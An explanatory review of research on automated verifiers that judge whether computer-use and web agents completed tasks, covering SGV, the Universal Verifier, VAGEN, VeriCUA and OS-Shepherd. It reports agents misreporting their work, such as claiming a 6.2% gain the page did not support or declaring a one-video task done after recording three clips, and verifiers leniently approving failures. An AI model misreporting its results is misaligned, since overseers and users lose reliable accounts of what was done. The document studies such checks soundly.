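Across all the verifiers, SGV reduced the number of failed runs they accepted by 19% to 45% on VisualWebArena and by 13% to 49% on OSWorld. It helped some of the weakest models least. With SGV, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite still accepted 58% of failed VisualWebArena runs, even though its task descriptions had helped a stronger verifier. A weak model probably has trouble checking a run against even a good description.

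Self-grounded verification (SGV) can help a mid-priced model as much as switching to a better model would. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash with SGV and no extended thinking had a true positive rate of 84% and a true negative rate of 71%, about the same as GPT-5 without SGV. On OSWorld, its balanced accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 88% for GPT-5.

Most verifiers remained lenient with SGV. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 29% of failed VisualWebArena runs and rejected 16% of successful ones. GPT-5 made both kinds of error at the same rate, 19%. On OSWorld, o4-mini ended up strict, rejecting 15% of successes and accepting 9% of failures. It is probably stricter than those figures suggest, because some of the failures it accepted may be successes that OSWorld's scripts wrongly marked as failures.

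### Better judgement or a higher bar?

A verifier can also reject more failures just by being stricter, without getting better at telling them from successes. Balanced accuracy partly controls for this, and it rose by 1.5 to 10.5 points for every verifier on both benchmarks. A more direct test is to compare SGV with a plain verifier that has a stricter cut-off, set so that both accept about the same share of successes.

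In the calibration experiment, Andrade and colleagues sampled eight verdicts per run from the plain verifier and tried different cut-offs for accepting a run. With one of these cut-offs, the plain verifier accepted 86% of successes in the 305 test runs and rejected 57% of failures. SGV accepted 84% of successes and rejected 71% of failures, so it caught about 23 more of the roughly 160 failures and wrongly rejected about three more successes. SGV used a single verdict per run and didn't need the 605 labelled runs that calibration required.

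SGV also spread out the verifier's stated confidence, and the share of runs with top scores fell from 74% to 55%. The area under the curve (AUC) rose from 65% to 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. It does not depend on any cut-off, so a stricter cut-off alone could not have produced this rise.

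A developer who has labels can combine SGV with calibration. Calibrating eight SGV verdicts per run gave a TPR of 79% and a TNR of 78%, with a bias of 1 point. Balanced accuracy rose by just 1 point over a single SGV verdict, so calibration mainly brought the false positive and false negative rates closer together.

Mistakes in the scripts explain very little of the gain. If 8% of VisualWebArena's recorded failures were really successes, a stricter verifier would get undeserved credit for rejecting them. But SGV made Gemini 2.5 Flash only 6 points more likely to reject a success, so these mislabeled successes would account for only about half a point (6% of 8%) of the 24-point gain.

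On the human-labelled VisualWebArena runs in AgentRewardBench, SGV raised the precision of the Gemini 2.5 Flash verifier from 73% to 80%. For every 100 successes it accepted, the number of failures it accepted fell from 37 to 25. With o4-mini, precision rose from 80% to 86%, close to the 85% of the benchmark's original scripts. Precision doesn't measure how many successes the verifiers wrongly rejected. Andrade and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own VisualWebArena runs, which came from a stronger agent. The published rates imply that its precision was lower there, rising from about 60% to 72% with SGV.

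Even with SGV, verifiers miss more failures on short runs than on long ones. In the test that averaged three verifiers, SGV raised the TNR on VisualWebArena runs of one to five steps from 40% to 60%, so the verifiers still accepted 40% of failures. On runs of more than 20 steps, verifiers with SGV rejected 85% of failures.

### When does the trade pay?

On VisualWebArena, SGV raised the TNR of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24 points and lowered its TPR by 6. For an agent with a true success rate of s, accuracy therefore changes by

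24·(1 − s) − 6·s percentage points

This is positive as long as s is below 24/(24 + 6), or 80%. More generally, if SGV adds G points to the TNR and costs L points of TPR, it improves accuracy whenever

s < G / (G + L)

| Agent's success rate | Accuracy without SGV | Accuracy with SGV | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 56% | 74% | +17 points |
| 47% | 67% | 77% | +10 points |
| 80% | 81% | 81% | 0 |
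| 86% | 84% | 82% | −2 points |
| 90% | 86% | 83% | −3 points |

The agents in the 2025 experiments were far below the break-even point. The best agents on OSWorld-Verified are now above it, so SGV would make a verifier like this one slightly less accurate at judging them.

Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but few developers would consider them equally harmful. If an accepted failure is c times as harmful as a rejected success, the condition becomes s < cG / (cG + L). With c = 3, SGV reduces the total harm from errors when the success rate is below 92%. If a rejected success is instead three times as harmful (c = 1/3), that limit falls to 57%.

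When used to filter training data, SGV lowers the share of failures among the accepted runs at any success rate, because it cuts accepted failures by a larger proportion than accepted successes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 86 of 100 runs. The plain verifier keeps about 85 runs, 7 of them failures, while the SGV verifier keeps 76, of which 4 are failures. The developer loses about five good examples to remove three bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily the agent can produce more runs.

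SGV could mislead most when scoring a strong agent. If an agent's true success rate is close to 85%, the plain verifier would report 85% because its errors happen to cancel, but the SGV verifier would report 76%. The SGV verifier starts to understate success once the true rate passes 64%, compared with 84% for the plain verifier. But SGV makes differences between agents easier to see. If the verifier's error rates are the same for both agents, a true gap of 10 points would show up as about 5.5 points with SGV, compared with 3.7 without it.

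### The rates will not stay fixed

All of these calculations unrealistically assume that the verifier's rates stay constant as the agent improves. Even across the five pairings of verifier and agent on VisualWebArena, the break-even point varied. It was 80% when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own agent, 70% when it judged the Gemini 2.0 agent, and 63% when Gemini 2.0 judged the GPT-4o agent.

The break-even point also changed between versions of the paper. In July 2025, Andrade and colleagues reported that SGV raised Gemini 2.5's TNR on web runs from 54% to 77% but cut its TPR from 89% to 75%, which puts the break-even point at 62%. Later repairs to the benchmark's scripts may explain part of the change, because some of the "successes" that SGV rejected in July were probably failures that an overly permissive script had passed.

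As agents improve, the rates could rise or fall. A stronger agent is more likely to sort by price before it buys, which would make SGV less likely to reject its successes. But it is also more likely to find an efficient route that the description doesn't mention, such as changing a setting with a shell command. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* lists two causes of wrongly rejected phone runs that seem relevant here. One is that the judge applies overly strict criteria to a kind of success it doesn't recognise. The other is that the run never visibly confirms an irreversible action, such as a deletion, even though the final state is consistent with success. A list of expected steps could make both errors more common.

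The TNR will probably fall as well. When Gemini 2.0 judged the stronger Gemini 2.5 agent, SGV raised the verifier's TNR only from 28% to 42%. No agent in these experiments came close to succeeding on 80% of tasks, so the break-even figure is an extrapolation. A developer with a strong agent would need to measure both rates again.

### Live supervision on VisualWebArena

In the live-supervision experiment on VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the agent and the verifier. When the agent declared the task done, the verifier judged the run. If the verifier judged the task incomplete, its written feedback went into the agent's context and the agent continued, up to a limit of 30 steps. On OSWorld, the agent was UI-TARS-1.5 and the limit was 50 steps. The benchmarks' scripts scored the finished runs, and the published success rates are averages of three repetitions.

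| Set-up | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45.0% | 21.7% |
| Plain verifier, check at the end | 46.1% | 23.4% |
| Plain verifier, check every five steps | 46.9% | 24.3% |
| SGV, check at the end | 54.0% | 24.9% |
| SGV, check every five steps | 54.9% | 26.5% |

On VisualWebArena, the plain verifier made almost no difference, as one would expect when it approves half of the failures. SGV added about 8 points to the plain verifier's result, or about 72 of the 910 tasks. In one run, the agent had found a product that closely matched the request but was not the cheapest, and the feedback led it to go back, sort the results and choose the right one.

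The gain also appears with a weaker model. When Gemini 2.0 Flash served as both agent and verifier, the agent succeeded on 36% of tasks with either no verifier or the plain verifier, and on 40% with SGV.

SGV supervision uses more tokens than running the agent alone but far fewer than tree search, in which the agent explores several branches before committing to one. In the July version of the experiment, the plain verifier raised token use to 1.5 times that of the unsupervised agent, and SGV raised it to 1.9 times. Two earlier tree-search agents used 4.9 and 9.3 times as many tokens. Some of SGV's extra tokens go to useful work, because an agent has more to do after its run is rejected.

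The paper reports inconsistent gains. One table lists the unsupervised agent at 45% and others at 47%, which makes the improvement either 9 points or 7. An appendix lists gains of 5 points on VisualWebArena and 2 on OSWorld. Those smaller figures are probably left over from the July version, which reported a rise from 46% to 50% on VisualWebArena and from 21.4% to 24.5% on OSWorld. Seven points is the best-supported figure for VisualWebArena because it also matches a breakdown of results by task.

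### Harmless and harmful rejections

According to that breakdown, the SGV verifier rejected a run that had already succeeded on 7.4% of tasks. In most of these cases the agent did extra work and still finished successfully, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success into failure. Of the tasks that had initially failed, 14% became successes after the verifier's feedback.

For an agent that starts at a 47% success rate, this means that over 910 tasks the verifier rejects about 67 good runs and spoils 7 of them. It also turns about 67 failed runs into successes, for a net gain of 60 tasks, or 6.6 points. Rejecting a good run is usually harmless because the verifier asks the agent to check further, not to undo its work, as in the run about the red boat. The run about Ohio and Pennsylvania was one of the few good runs that a rejection spoiled.

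The benchmark may make such rejections look safer than they are in ordinary use. In the run with the canvas print, the agent had already placed the order when the SGV verifier rejected it for not showing that the print was the cheapest. In a real shop, an agent that received this feedback could buy a second print. Checking before the order would avoid this, but in the main experiment on VisualWebArena, the verifier intervened only after the agent had stopped.

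During live supervision, feedback turned 14% of failures into successes and about 1.7% of successes into failures. By the same arithmetic, if those rates stayed constant, feedback would help any agent that succeeds on less than about 89% of tasks. This break-even point is higher than the 80% for verdicts because an agent can recover from a wrong rejection, whereas a wrong verdict on a finished run counts as an error.

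Most of the failures that the verifier catches remain failures. If it rejects the same share of failed runs as it did offline (71%), it catches about 342 of the 482 initial failures, and the agent repairs roughly one in five of those. Andrade and colleagues describe a run in which the agent received correct feedback from the verifier, to calculate shipping costs before leaving a review, but then took a series of poor actions and never recovered.

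The experiments lack a control in which a supervisor rejects every run once and sends the agent a standard message to check its work. If this turned one failure in five into a success and one success in nine into a failure, the same proportions as among the runs that SGV rejected, about 95 tasks would be gained and 46 lost. The net gain would be about 5 points, not far below SGV's 6.6. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because generic advice should fix fewer runs than specific feedback. But without this control, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depends on the verifier correctly identifying failed runs.

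### OSWorld and checks every five steps

On OSWorld, SGV raises success from 24.3% to 26.5% over a plain verifier on the same schedule of checks, a gain of 2.2 points, or about 8 of 369 tasks. The plain verifier accounts for more than half of the total rise from the 21.7% in the table's first row. With checks only at the end, SGV adds 1.5 points, or 5 or 6 tasks. Differences this small could easily come from variation between runs.

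SGV improved verdicts on OSWorld by nearly as much as on VisualWebArena, so the verifier's accuracy doesn't explain why the agent gained so little. UI-TARS may not be good at acting on written criticism, and many of the tasks it fails are presumably beyond its abilities.

With either verifier, checking every five steps was slightly better than checking at the end. Andrade and colleagues adopted this schedule for OSWorld because UI-TARS could quickly get into a state that was hard to recover from, for example by deleting a file. Feedback given only after the agent stops can't restore the file.

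Results for individual applications are less clear. With SGV, success was higher with checks every five steps than with a check at the end in Thunderbird, an email program (47% vs. 36%), and in the browser (35% vs. 30%). It was lower in LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program (29% vs. 35%), and in the code editor VS Code (57% vs. 62%). Each application has only 37 tasks on average, so a few runs can produce differences like these. Frequent checks could also do harm by interrupting an agent partway through a sensible sequence of steps. A verifier with a list of everything the task requires might be especially prone to this.

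On VisualWebArena, checking the agent regularly with SGV added only about a point over checking it once at the end. An agent that opens the wrong product page can usually click back, so it loses little by waiting until the end for a verdict.

### Learning from repeated attempts

Andrade and colleagues also tested SGV with Reflexion, a method in which an agent retries a task using notes from earlier attempts. After each attempt, the agent received the verifier's verdict of success or failure and a prompt to explain why it had succeeded or failed. A false acceptance hides the agent's mistake and can lead it to record a bad strategy as a good one.

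When the oracle scripts replaced the model as verifier, the agent's success rate rose by up to 21 points over repeated attempts, which shows how much it could gain from accurate verdicts. With SGV, it rose by up to 10.4 points, about half as much. Andrade and colleagues report on their project page that agreement bias held back improvement with the plain verifier, while SGV led to gains from one attempt to the next.

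The oracle is an upper bound in the sense that no model could have more accurate information about what the benchmark will count as success. But some of its advantage comes from matching the scripts even when they are too permissive. Retries can also raise the success rate without any learning, because an agent that fails once may succeed the next time by chance. Letting the agent retry rejected tasks without its reflections would show how much they contributed.

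Besides SGV, the experiment used the reflection prompt to control agreement bias. The prompt asked the agent to list possible reasons for the outcome before writing its advice, because the researchers had noticed that the agent otherwise tended to agree with what it had done before. So agreement bias can affect the agent's own notes as well as the verdict.

### The robot

The third test of live supervision used the task from the robomimic benchmark in which a simulated robot had to assemble a stand and then hang a tool on it. A diffusion policy, a model that generates short sequences of movements, controlled the robot's arm. Every 20 time steps, the verifier received the task description and the first and latest images. If the verifier labeled the attempt off track, the policy generated a new sequence. In the comparison condition, the policy replanned only when the simulator confirmed that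 part of the task was finished.

| Supervision | First part completed | Both parts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator signal | 68% | 24% |
| Plain verifier | 78% | 16% |
| SGV | 72% | 32% |

Andrade and colleagues describe SGV as outperforming oracle supervision by 8 points, or 16 successes to 12 with 50 trials per condition. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +26 points, so the result is compatible with no benefit. The evidence that SGV outperforms the plain verifier, with 16 successes to 8, is stronger but still uncertain.

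The verifier sometimes made mistakes, but it could signal to the policy that an attempt was going wrong, which makes it less surprising that a model could beat an oracle here. The simulator's signal was perfectly accurate, but it came only when part of the task was complete.

A related robotics result shows that a stricter verifier can miss many real successes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a model that judged whether a robot had moved a can to the right place. Tuning the model's instruction on three demonstrations cut its false positive rate from 26.1% to 0% on the demonstration clips, but its true positive rate fell to 68.8%. Even if the true positive rate had started at 100%, the change would have improved accuracy for robots that succeed less than about 46% of the time, and that threshold would be higher if the rate had started lower. But the model would still miss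 nearly a third of the successes, which matters a great deal if they are the only examples the robot has to learn from.

### Where the record came from

According to the abstract in the ICLR 2026 proceedings, the SGV-supervised agent beat the previous best result on VisualWebArena by 20 points. It scored 54%, compared with 34% for the earlier record, set by one of the tree-search agents. Results from before and after the environment repairs can be used to separate the effect of the repairs from the rest of the gain.

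| Step | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | 34% | |
| New agent, original environment, no verifier | 41% | +7 points |
| Same agent, repaired environment | 47% | +6 points |
| Same agent with SGV | 54% | +7 points |

Thirteen points of the 20-point lead do not come from SGV. Seven come from the stronger agent, which keeps a record of its earlier thoughts and actions to avoid getting stuck in loops, and which used a newer model than at least one of the older agents. Another six come from fixing the environment and its scripts. In the original environment, for instance, an ordinary click often could not select an option from a drop-down menu, so an agent trying to sort products by price could get stuck. The earlier agents ran without these fixes, and in the original environment the lead would have been 14 points.

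SGV raised the success rate by 7 points in both the original environment (from 41% to 48%) and the repaired one, so the repairs don't undermine the evidence for SGV.

### Independent tests

All of the results above come from the group that invented SGV. As of early December 2026, no independent replication appears to have been published. ICLR accepted the paper, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments.

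Later work on verifiers has mostly compared designs other than SGV. *VeriCUA* compares its system with a plain model judge, an automatically generated verifier, and two structured judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, but not with SGV. The OSReward study leaves testing prompts that explicitly make judges check for completion to future work.

The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) could be mistaken for a replication because it uses "SGV" for Semantic Guided Verification, a different method for sorting runs before training. In this method, a model extracts key points from a task and checks the run against them. For a task such as posting in a group, the key points are entering the right group, filling in the title and body, and confirming that the post was published. The report uses the results to decide which runs to keep, repair or discard. The idea is related, but the results are not evidence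 about self-grounded verification.

A replication would be fairly easy. Andrade and colleagues have released their code, models and data, along with VisualWebArena-Lite, a 305-task subset. On that subset, SGV raised the agent's success rate from 46% to 54%, a gain similar to that on the full benchmark. A more informative test would use new runs, such as OSReward's, which have human labels and come from several stronger agents. It would show whether SGV still catches failed runs that look complete, and how many good runs it rejects when the agent can find better ways to do the task than the verifier can.

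## Do verifiers that gather their own evidence do better?

Self-grounded verification (SGV) gives the model a standard that doesn't depend on the run, but the only evidence about the result is still what the run recorded. If the agent's file never saved and no screenshot shows this, a good description of the task can't reveal it. Several verifiers from 2026 take other approaches. One writes a detailed rubric and searches every screenshot, others inspect the computer after the agent has stopped, and another is a small model trained to catch failed runs. Verifiers that inspected a live machine accepted at most half as many failed runs as simple verifiers did. On recorded runs the gains were smaller, and some came from stricter judging.

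### The Universal Verifier's rubrics

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier for web tasks. Like SGV, it first prompts a model with the task but not the run. SGV has the model describe how people usually do the task, whereas the Universal Verifier has it write criteria that a successful run must meet, each worth a number of points.

An early version of Rosset and colleagues' verifier wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single request. The model wrote lenient criteria that the agent could satisfy, or criteria that matched what the agent had done. The researchers called this confirmation bias and fixed it by splitting the request in two. Andrade and colleagues had found the same thing with SGV, which barely helped when the model wrote the description and the verdict together.

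One of the design's four principles is that criteria should be specific and should not overlap. Models tend to add requirements that the user never stated. For example, one task was to find a live music event on Eventbrite and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, so the run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those extra criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. The researchers informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement during development.

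Another principle is to score the agent's work separately from the result. The process score is

process score = points earned / points available

counting only the criteria that apply. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the second criterion counts only when the organic ones are unavailable. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can have a full process score and a failed outcome.

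The rubric also separates mistakes from obstacles that the agent couldn't control, and it penalises each mistake only once. In one run, the agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not for reporting Timberlake's net worth, although the outcome was still a failure.

The last principle is to search all the screenshots without putting them all in one request. The model rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for each. It also scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions alone and then with the screenshots, because a difference between the two scores can expose a false claim. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave 2.8%.

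### How low is its false positive rate?

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier verifiers on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators from Browserbase. They also reran the earlier verifiers with GPT-5.2, the model that the Universal Verifier uses. The table shows the share of runs each verifier accepted.

| Verifier and model | Successes, in-house | Failures, in-house | Successes, Browserbase | Failures, Browserbase |
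|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 76% | 45% | 88% | 60% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 56% | 10% | 82% | 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 67% | 22% | 88% | 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 43% | 7% | 71% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

The main comparison, near zero against at least 45% and 22%, is between verifiers that use different models. With GPT-5.2, the earlier verifiers accepted only 7% to 10% of the in-house failures. But they also rejected many more successes, so the Universal Verifier's balanced accuracy was about 10 points higher than that of the better of the two. Its design also helped with weaker models. When both used GPT-4o, its balanced accuracy was 76% and WebVoyager's was about 66%.

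The false positive rate depends on the model as well as the verifier's design. When GPT-4o both wrote and scored the rubrics, the system accepted 36% of the in-house failures. Giving GPT-4o GPT-5.2's rubrics lowered the rate only to 34%, a difference of one run. For o4-mini, the same change lowered it from 15% to 7%. So a good standard is not enough if the model can't check a run against it, as with the weakest SGV verifiers.

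The labels also favour the Universal Verifier. Its developers repeatedly tested their changes on the in-house runs, so the 1% comes from the data they used to improve it. The in-house experts also followed guidelines based on the same principles as the verifier.

The Browserbase labels have a different problem, because annotators finalised them after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts. Based on the published rates, the annotators called about 30 of the 106 runs successful before seeing the verdicts and about 17 afterwards. Against the original labels, the verifier accepted only 38% of the successes and 5% of the failures, so its balanced accuracy was about 67%, compared with 80% against the final labels. Some of the changes corrected real mistakes, such as the overlooked cheaper Porsche, so the original labels aren't necessarily better. But the earlier verifiers' verdicts had no chance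 to influence the annotators, and Rosset and colleagues don't report how those verifiers score against the original labels. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager was only about 4 points behind the Universal Verifier in balanced accuracy, even on the final labels.

The choice of verifier can greatly change an agent's reported success rate. A GPT-5 agent's success rate on WebVoyager's own tasks was 91% according to WebVoyager's verifier and 71% according to the Universal Verifier. The true rate may be in between, because the Universal Verifier missed about 30% of successes in both labelled sets.

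### VAGEN looks beyond the recording

The Universal Verifier can search a recording thoroughly, but it can't find what the recording leaves out. VAGEN, from Cui and colleagues, is itself an agent that can use the computer after the run. It proceeds from cheap evidence to expensive evidence:

1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and explanations.
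2. If these don't settle the matter, it opens earlier screenshots.
3. If it still lacks evidence, it runs commands to inspect files and settings, or operates the interface itself.

For a task such as buying a book, the agent has to search, order and pay, but the verifier may only need to open the order page. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and verifier, VAGEN accepted 95% of the OSWorld runs that humans had labelled successful and about 11% of those labelled failed. ZeroGUI, which uses only screenshots, accepted 88% of the successful runs and 25% of the failed ones. VAGEN therefore recognised both successes and failures better, which a higher threshold for acceptance could not achieve alone.

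The improvement seems to come mainly from access to the computer. When the researchers removed the tools for interacting with it, VAGEN's agreement with OSWorld's scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, close to ZeroGUI's 77.2%. Agreement fell further without clicking and typing (to 79.4%) than without commands and code (to 82.0%).

Better verdicts also led to better training. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 6,000 tasks, with different verifiers supplying the reward. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN, and to 30.5% with the next best verifier, ProRe, which also interacts with the environment.

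### VeriCUA doesn't take the agent's word for it

VeriCUA, from Sun, Yu and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong, adds explicit rules about what counts as evidence. Before writing a rubric, it inspects the agent's environment. On a phone, for instance, it finds out which apps are installed, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised. Someone who asks an agent to save a note doesn't say where the app stores notes, and a verifier that guesses the wrong folder could conclude that the note is missing.

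The rubric describes only the final state. The prompt for recorded runs tells the model not to invent requirements about the process, because the route doesn't matter if the final state is right. This should help VeriCUA accept unusual routes that an SGV verifier might reject, such as changing Chrome's language with a shell command.

The verifier then chooses checks for each requirement. It can take a new screenshot, read a file or query a database, and it uses what it finds to choose the next check. It can only read from the machine, so it can't complete the task or damage the agent's work by mistake.

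VeriCUA labels each piece of evidence "attested" or "asserted". Files, database entries and screenshots from after an action are attested. The agent's closing message and screenshots from before the action whose effect is being checked are asserted. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but that evidence can't satisfy a requirement alone. The software also rejects any finding that cites a check the verifier never ran. In the deodorant run, the verifier without SGV claimed that the product was the cheapest but cited nothing, so the claim would not count under VeriCUA's rules.

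On a live machine, VeriCUA can confirm a requirement with one lasting piece of attested evidence, such as the contents of a file. It needs two separate checks that refute a requirement to call it unmet. It reports success if every mandatory requirement is met and failure if any is unmet. Otherwise, it abstains.

One Android task required a single video. The agent recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. Two verifiers accepted the run, but VeriCUA read the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected the run.

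### VeriCUA on live machines

Sun, Yu and colleagues tested VeriCUA on OSWorld, phone tasks from AndroidWorld and scientific software tasks from ScienceBoard. They used the benchmarks' scripts as the reference and ran all the verifiers on Gemini 3 Flash. The "generated script" verifier has the model write a checking program for each task and runs it once.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Runs decided |
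|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Single-pass | 75.0% | 27.9% | 100% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 78.1% | 25.9% | 100% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 71.3% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Single-pass | 60.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 72.5% | 21.7% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 60.0% | 5.4% | 70% |
| AndroidWorld | Single-pass | 69.7% | 15.4% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 84.8% | 16.9% | 100% |
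| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 87.9% | 7.7% | 82% |

VeriCUA accepted far fewer failures than the single-pass verifier on all three benchmarks. It accepted the same share of successes on ScienceBoard and a larger share on AndroidWorld. The generated scripts did poorly on ScienceBoard, where some searched for the application's data in the wrong place.

VeriCUA abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, and the table counts every abstention as a rejection. The published figures imply that, of 201 failed OSWorld runs, it accepted 28, rejected about 136 and abstained on about 37. Counting only the failures on which it reached a verdict, it accepted about 17% instead of 13.9%. On ScienceBoard, the same calculation gives about 8% instead of 5.4%. The abstentions therefore explain only a little of the difference between VeriCUA and the single-pass verifier.

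VeriCUA failed to accept about 46 successful runs on OSWorld, but it wrongly judged only about 4 of them to be failures and abstained on the rest. A developer collecting training data can discard the runs it abstained on. Someone scoring an agent would have to judge those runs another way, because counting them all as failures would understate the agent's success rate.

The single-pass verifier was also a weak baseline. It received only the instruction and the final screenshot, and it gave a one-word answer. The verifiers in the SGV experiments received the whole run and wrote out their reasoning, so part of VeriCUA's advantage may come from more input and longer reasoning rather than from inspecting files.

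Errors in OSWorld's scripts complicate the comparison further. An audit by Sun, Yu and colleagues suggests that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives were successes that the scripts had marked as failures. If the single-pass verifier also accepted those 18 runs, the corrected false positive rates would be about 5% for VeriCUA and 21% for the single-pass verifier.

In an experiment on AndroidWorld, VeriCUA accepted 3 of 41 failures when it had only screenshots and descriptions of the interface, and also 3 when it had access to stored data. But access raised the share of successes it accepted from 58% to 88%, because it abstained on fewer runs. The rules about evidence may keep false positives low, while access to stored data lets the verifier confirm more successes. With only 41 failures, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of access on false positives.

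### Does a separate standard help on recorded runs?

VeriCUA can also judge a recorded run. It goes through the recording up to three times, looking for supporting and contradicting evidence. If this doesn't settle the verdict, it uses an ordinary single-pass judgment made before the search.

Sun, Yu and colleagues compared it with CUAJudge, which derives up to six key points from the task and checks them against the run, so CUAJudge is an indirect test of whether a self-written standard improves judgment. The table gives results on the hard subset of OSReward. The last two columns were calculated from the published accuracy and balanced accuracy and the subset's 86 successes and 198 failures.

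| Verifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Implied TPR | Implied TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 57.4% | 64.8% | 84% | 46% |
| CUAJudge | 63.4% | 62.5% | 60% | 65% |
| OS-Themis (milestones) | 65.7% | 63.2% | 57% | 70% |
| VeriCUA | 70.4% | 68.3% | 63% | 74% |

CUAJudge was more accurate than the single-pass verifier but had lower balanced accuracy. It caught about 37 more failures but wrongly rejected about 20 more successes. This raised accuracy because failures outnumber successes by more than two to one in this subset. The checklist seems to have made the verifier stricter without making it better at telling successes from failures.

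Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with a better model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not fix this. On the hard subset, CUAJudge's balanced accuracy fell from 62.5% to 58.4%, while VeriCUA's rose from 68.3% to 69.2%.

The checklist did better on recorded runs from WebArena, AndroidWorld and OSWorld, where CUAJudge's balanced accuracy was 2.0, 1.1 and 4.5 points higher than the single-pass verifier's. Writing its own standard may help a verifier catch ordinary failures, such as a skipped step, but not runs that look complete and fail on a detail.

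This is weak evidence about SGV. The researchers had reduced CUAJudge from four stages to a single request, so the model derived its key points while it could already see the run. Andrade and colleagues found this arrangement nearly useless, and SGV avoids it. The inputs also differed. The single-pass verifier received the agent's thoughts and the last three screenshots, while CUAJudge received up to six screenshots and none of the thoughts.

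On recordings, VeriCUA outperforms a single request in only some comparisons. With the same Gemini 3 Flash model, a single request using OSReward's standard prompt had a balanced accuracy of 88.2% on the full benchmark, compared with VeriCUA's 86.3%. On the hard subset, VeriCUA led 68.3% to 65.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 beat VeriCUA on both with a single request, although only by about a percentage point on the hard subset. Searching a fixed recording can uncover evidence that a quick reading missed, but only if the recording contains it.

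### Learning what to check

Access to a live machine helps only if the verifier uses it well. A different system also named *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose its checks and decide when to stop. In the paper's example, every slide in a presentation needs notes, so a single slide without notes proves failure. GPT-5.4 instead asked for a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict.

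The system has two parts. A judge lists the conditions for success and decides which ones need checking, and a separate model operates the computer to check them. Training changes only the judge. It receives the highest reward for a correct verdict without further checks and a slightly lower one for a correct verdict after them. The penalty for a wrong verdict is larger if the judge made no checks, and the penalty for failing to reach a verdict is the largest.

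The verifier gets only one training attempt per run, because its checks can change the machine and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the same state. The researchers therefore compare rewards across many runs rather than across several attempts to verify the same one.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, 4B model | 71.5% | 73.0% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
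| VAGEN, 4B model | 65.3% | 70.3% | 56.3% | 64.0% |
| Untrained judge, 4B model | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Untrained judge, GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Trained judge, 4B model | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

The table shows agreement with the benchmarks' scripts. With this small model, VAGEN did worse on OSWorld than ZeroGUI, which can't inspect anything. Letting a verifier gather its own evidence may help little, or even hurt, if the model chooses its checks badly.

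Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that strategy matters more than model size. The averages support this, but on OSWorld the untrained GPT-5.4 judge matched the trained one. The researchers trained only on OSWorld, where training improved the 4B judge by 8 points, compared with 4 on MobileWorld and about 1 on WebArena-Verified. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the judge became less lenient, and a judge that learns from scripts may learn their mistakes.

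### OS-Shepherd trains the bias away

Developers can also change the model instead of giving it more evidence. Sun, Cheng and colleagues, who made OSReward, trained two open models called OS-Shepherd to judge recorded runs in one request. The models have 9 billion and 35 billion parameters.

Human labels for so much data would have been too expensive, so several strong model judges labeled the runs instead. A run was kept only if nearly all the judges agreed on the verdict and none of the strongest dissented. About 85% of the runs met this standard. The final training set has 96,600 examples from about 70,000 runs, with written reasoning as well as verdicts, and 41% are failures. This selection removes many doubtful labels, but it can't remove mistakes that all the judges share, such as labeling a failed run a success.

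After ordinary training on these examples, the model still accepted too many false successes. The researchers then collected about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes, that the model judged wrongly when it gave its most likely answer but sometimes judged correctly when they sampled its answers at random. For each run, reinforcement learning sampled eight verdicts, compared their rewards and strengthened the better ones. A correct verdict earned 1.0, a wrong one in the right format 0.1, and a badly formatted answer nothing. The researchers chose runs the model could sometimes judge correctly because it would have no correct answer to learn from if all eight verdicts were wrong.

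The results for both sizes, before and after all the training, are as follows.

| Model | TPR | TNR | TPR, hard subset | TNR, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 99% → 87% | 60% → 86% | 98% → 66% | 14% → 58% |
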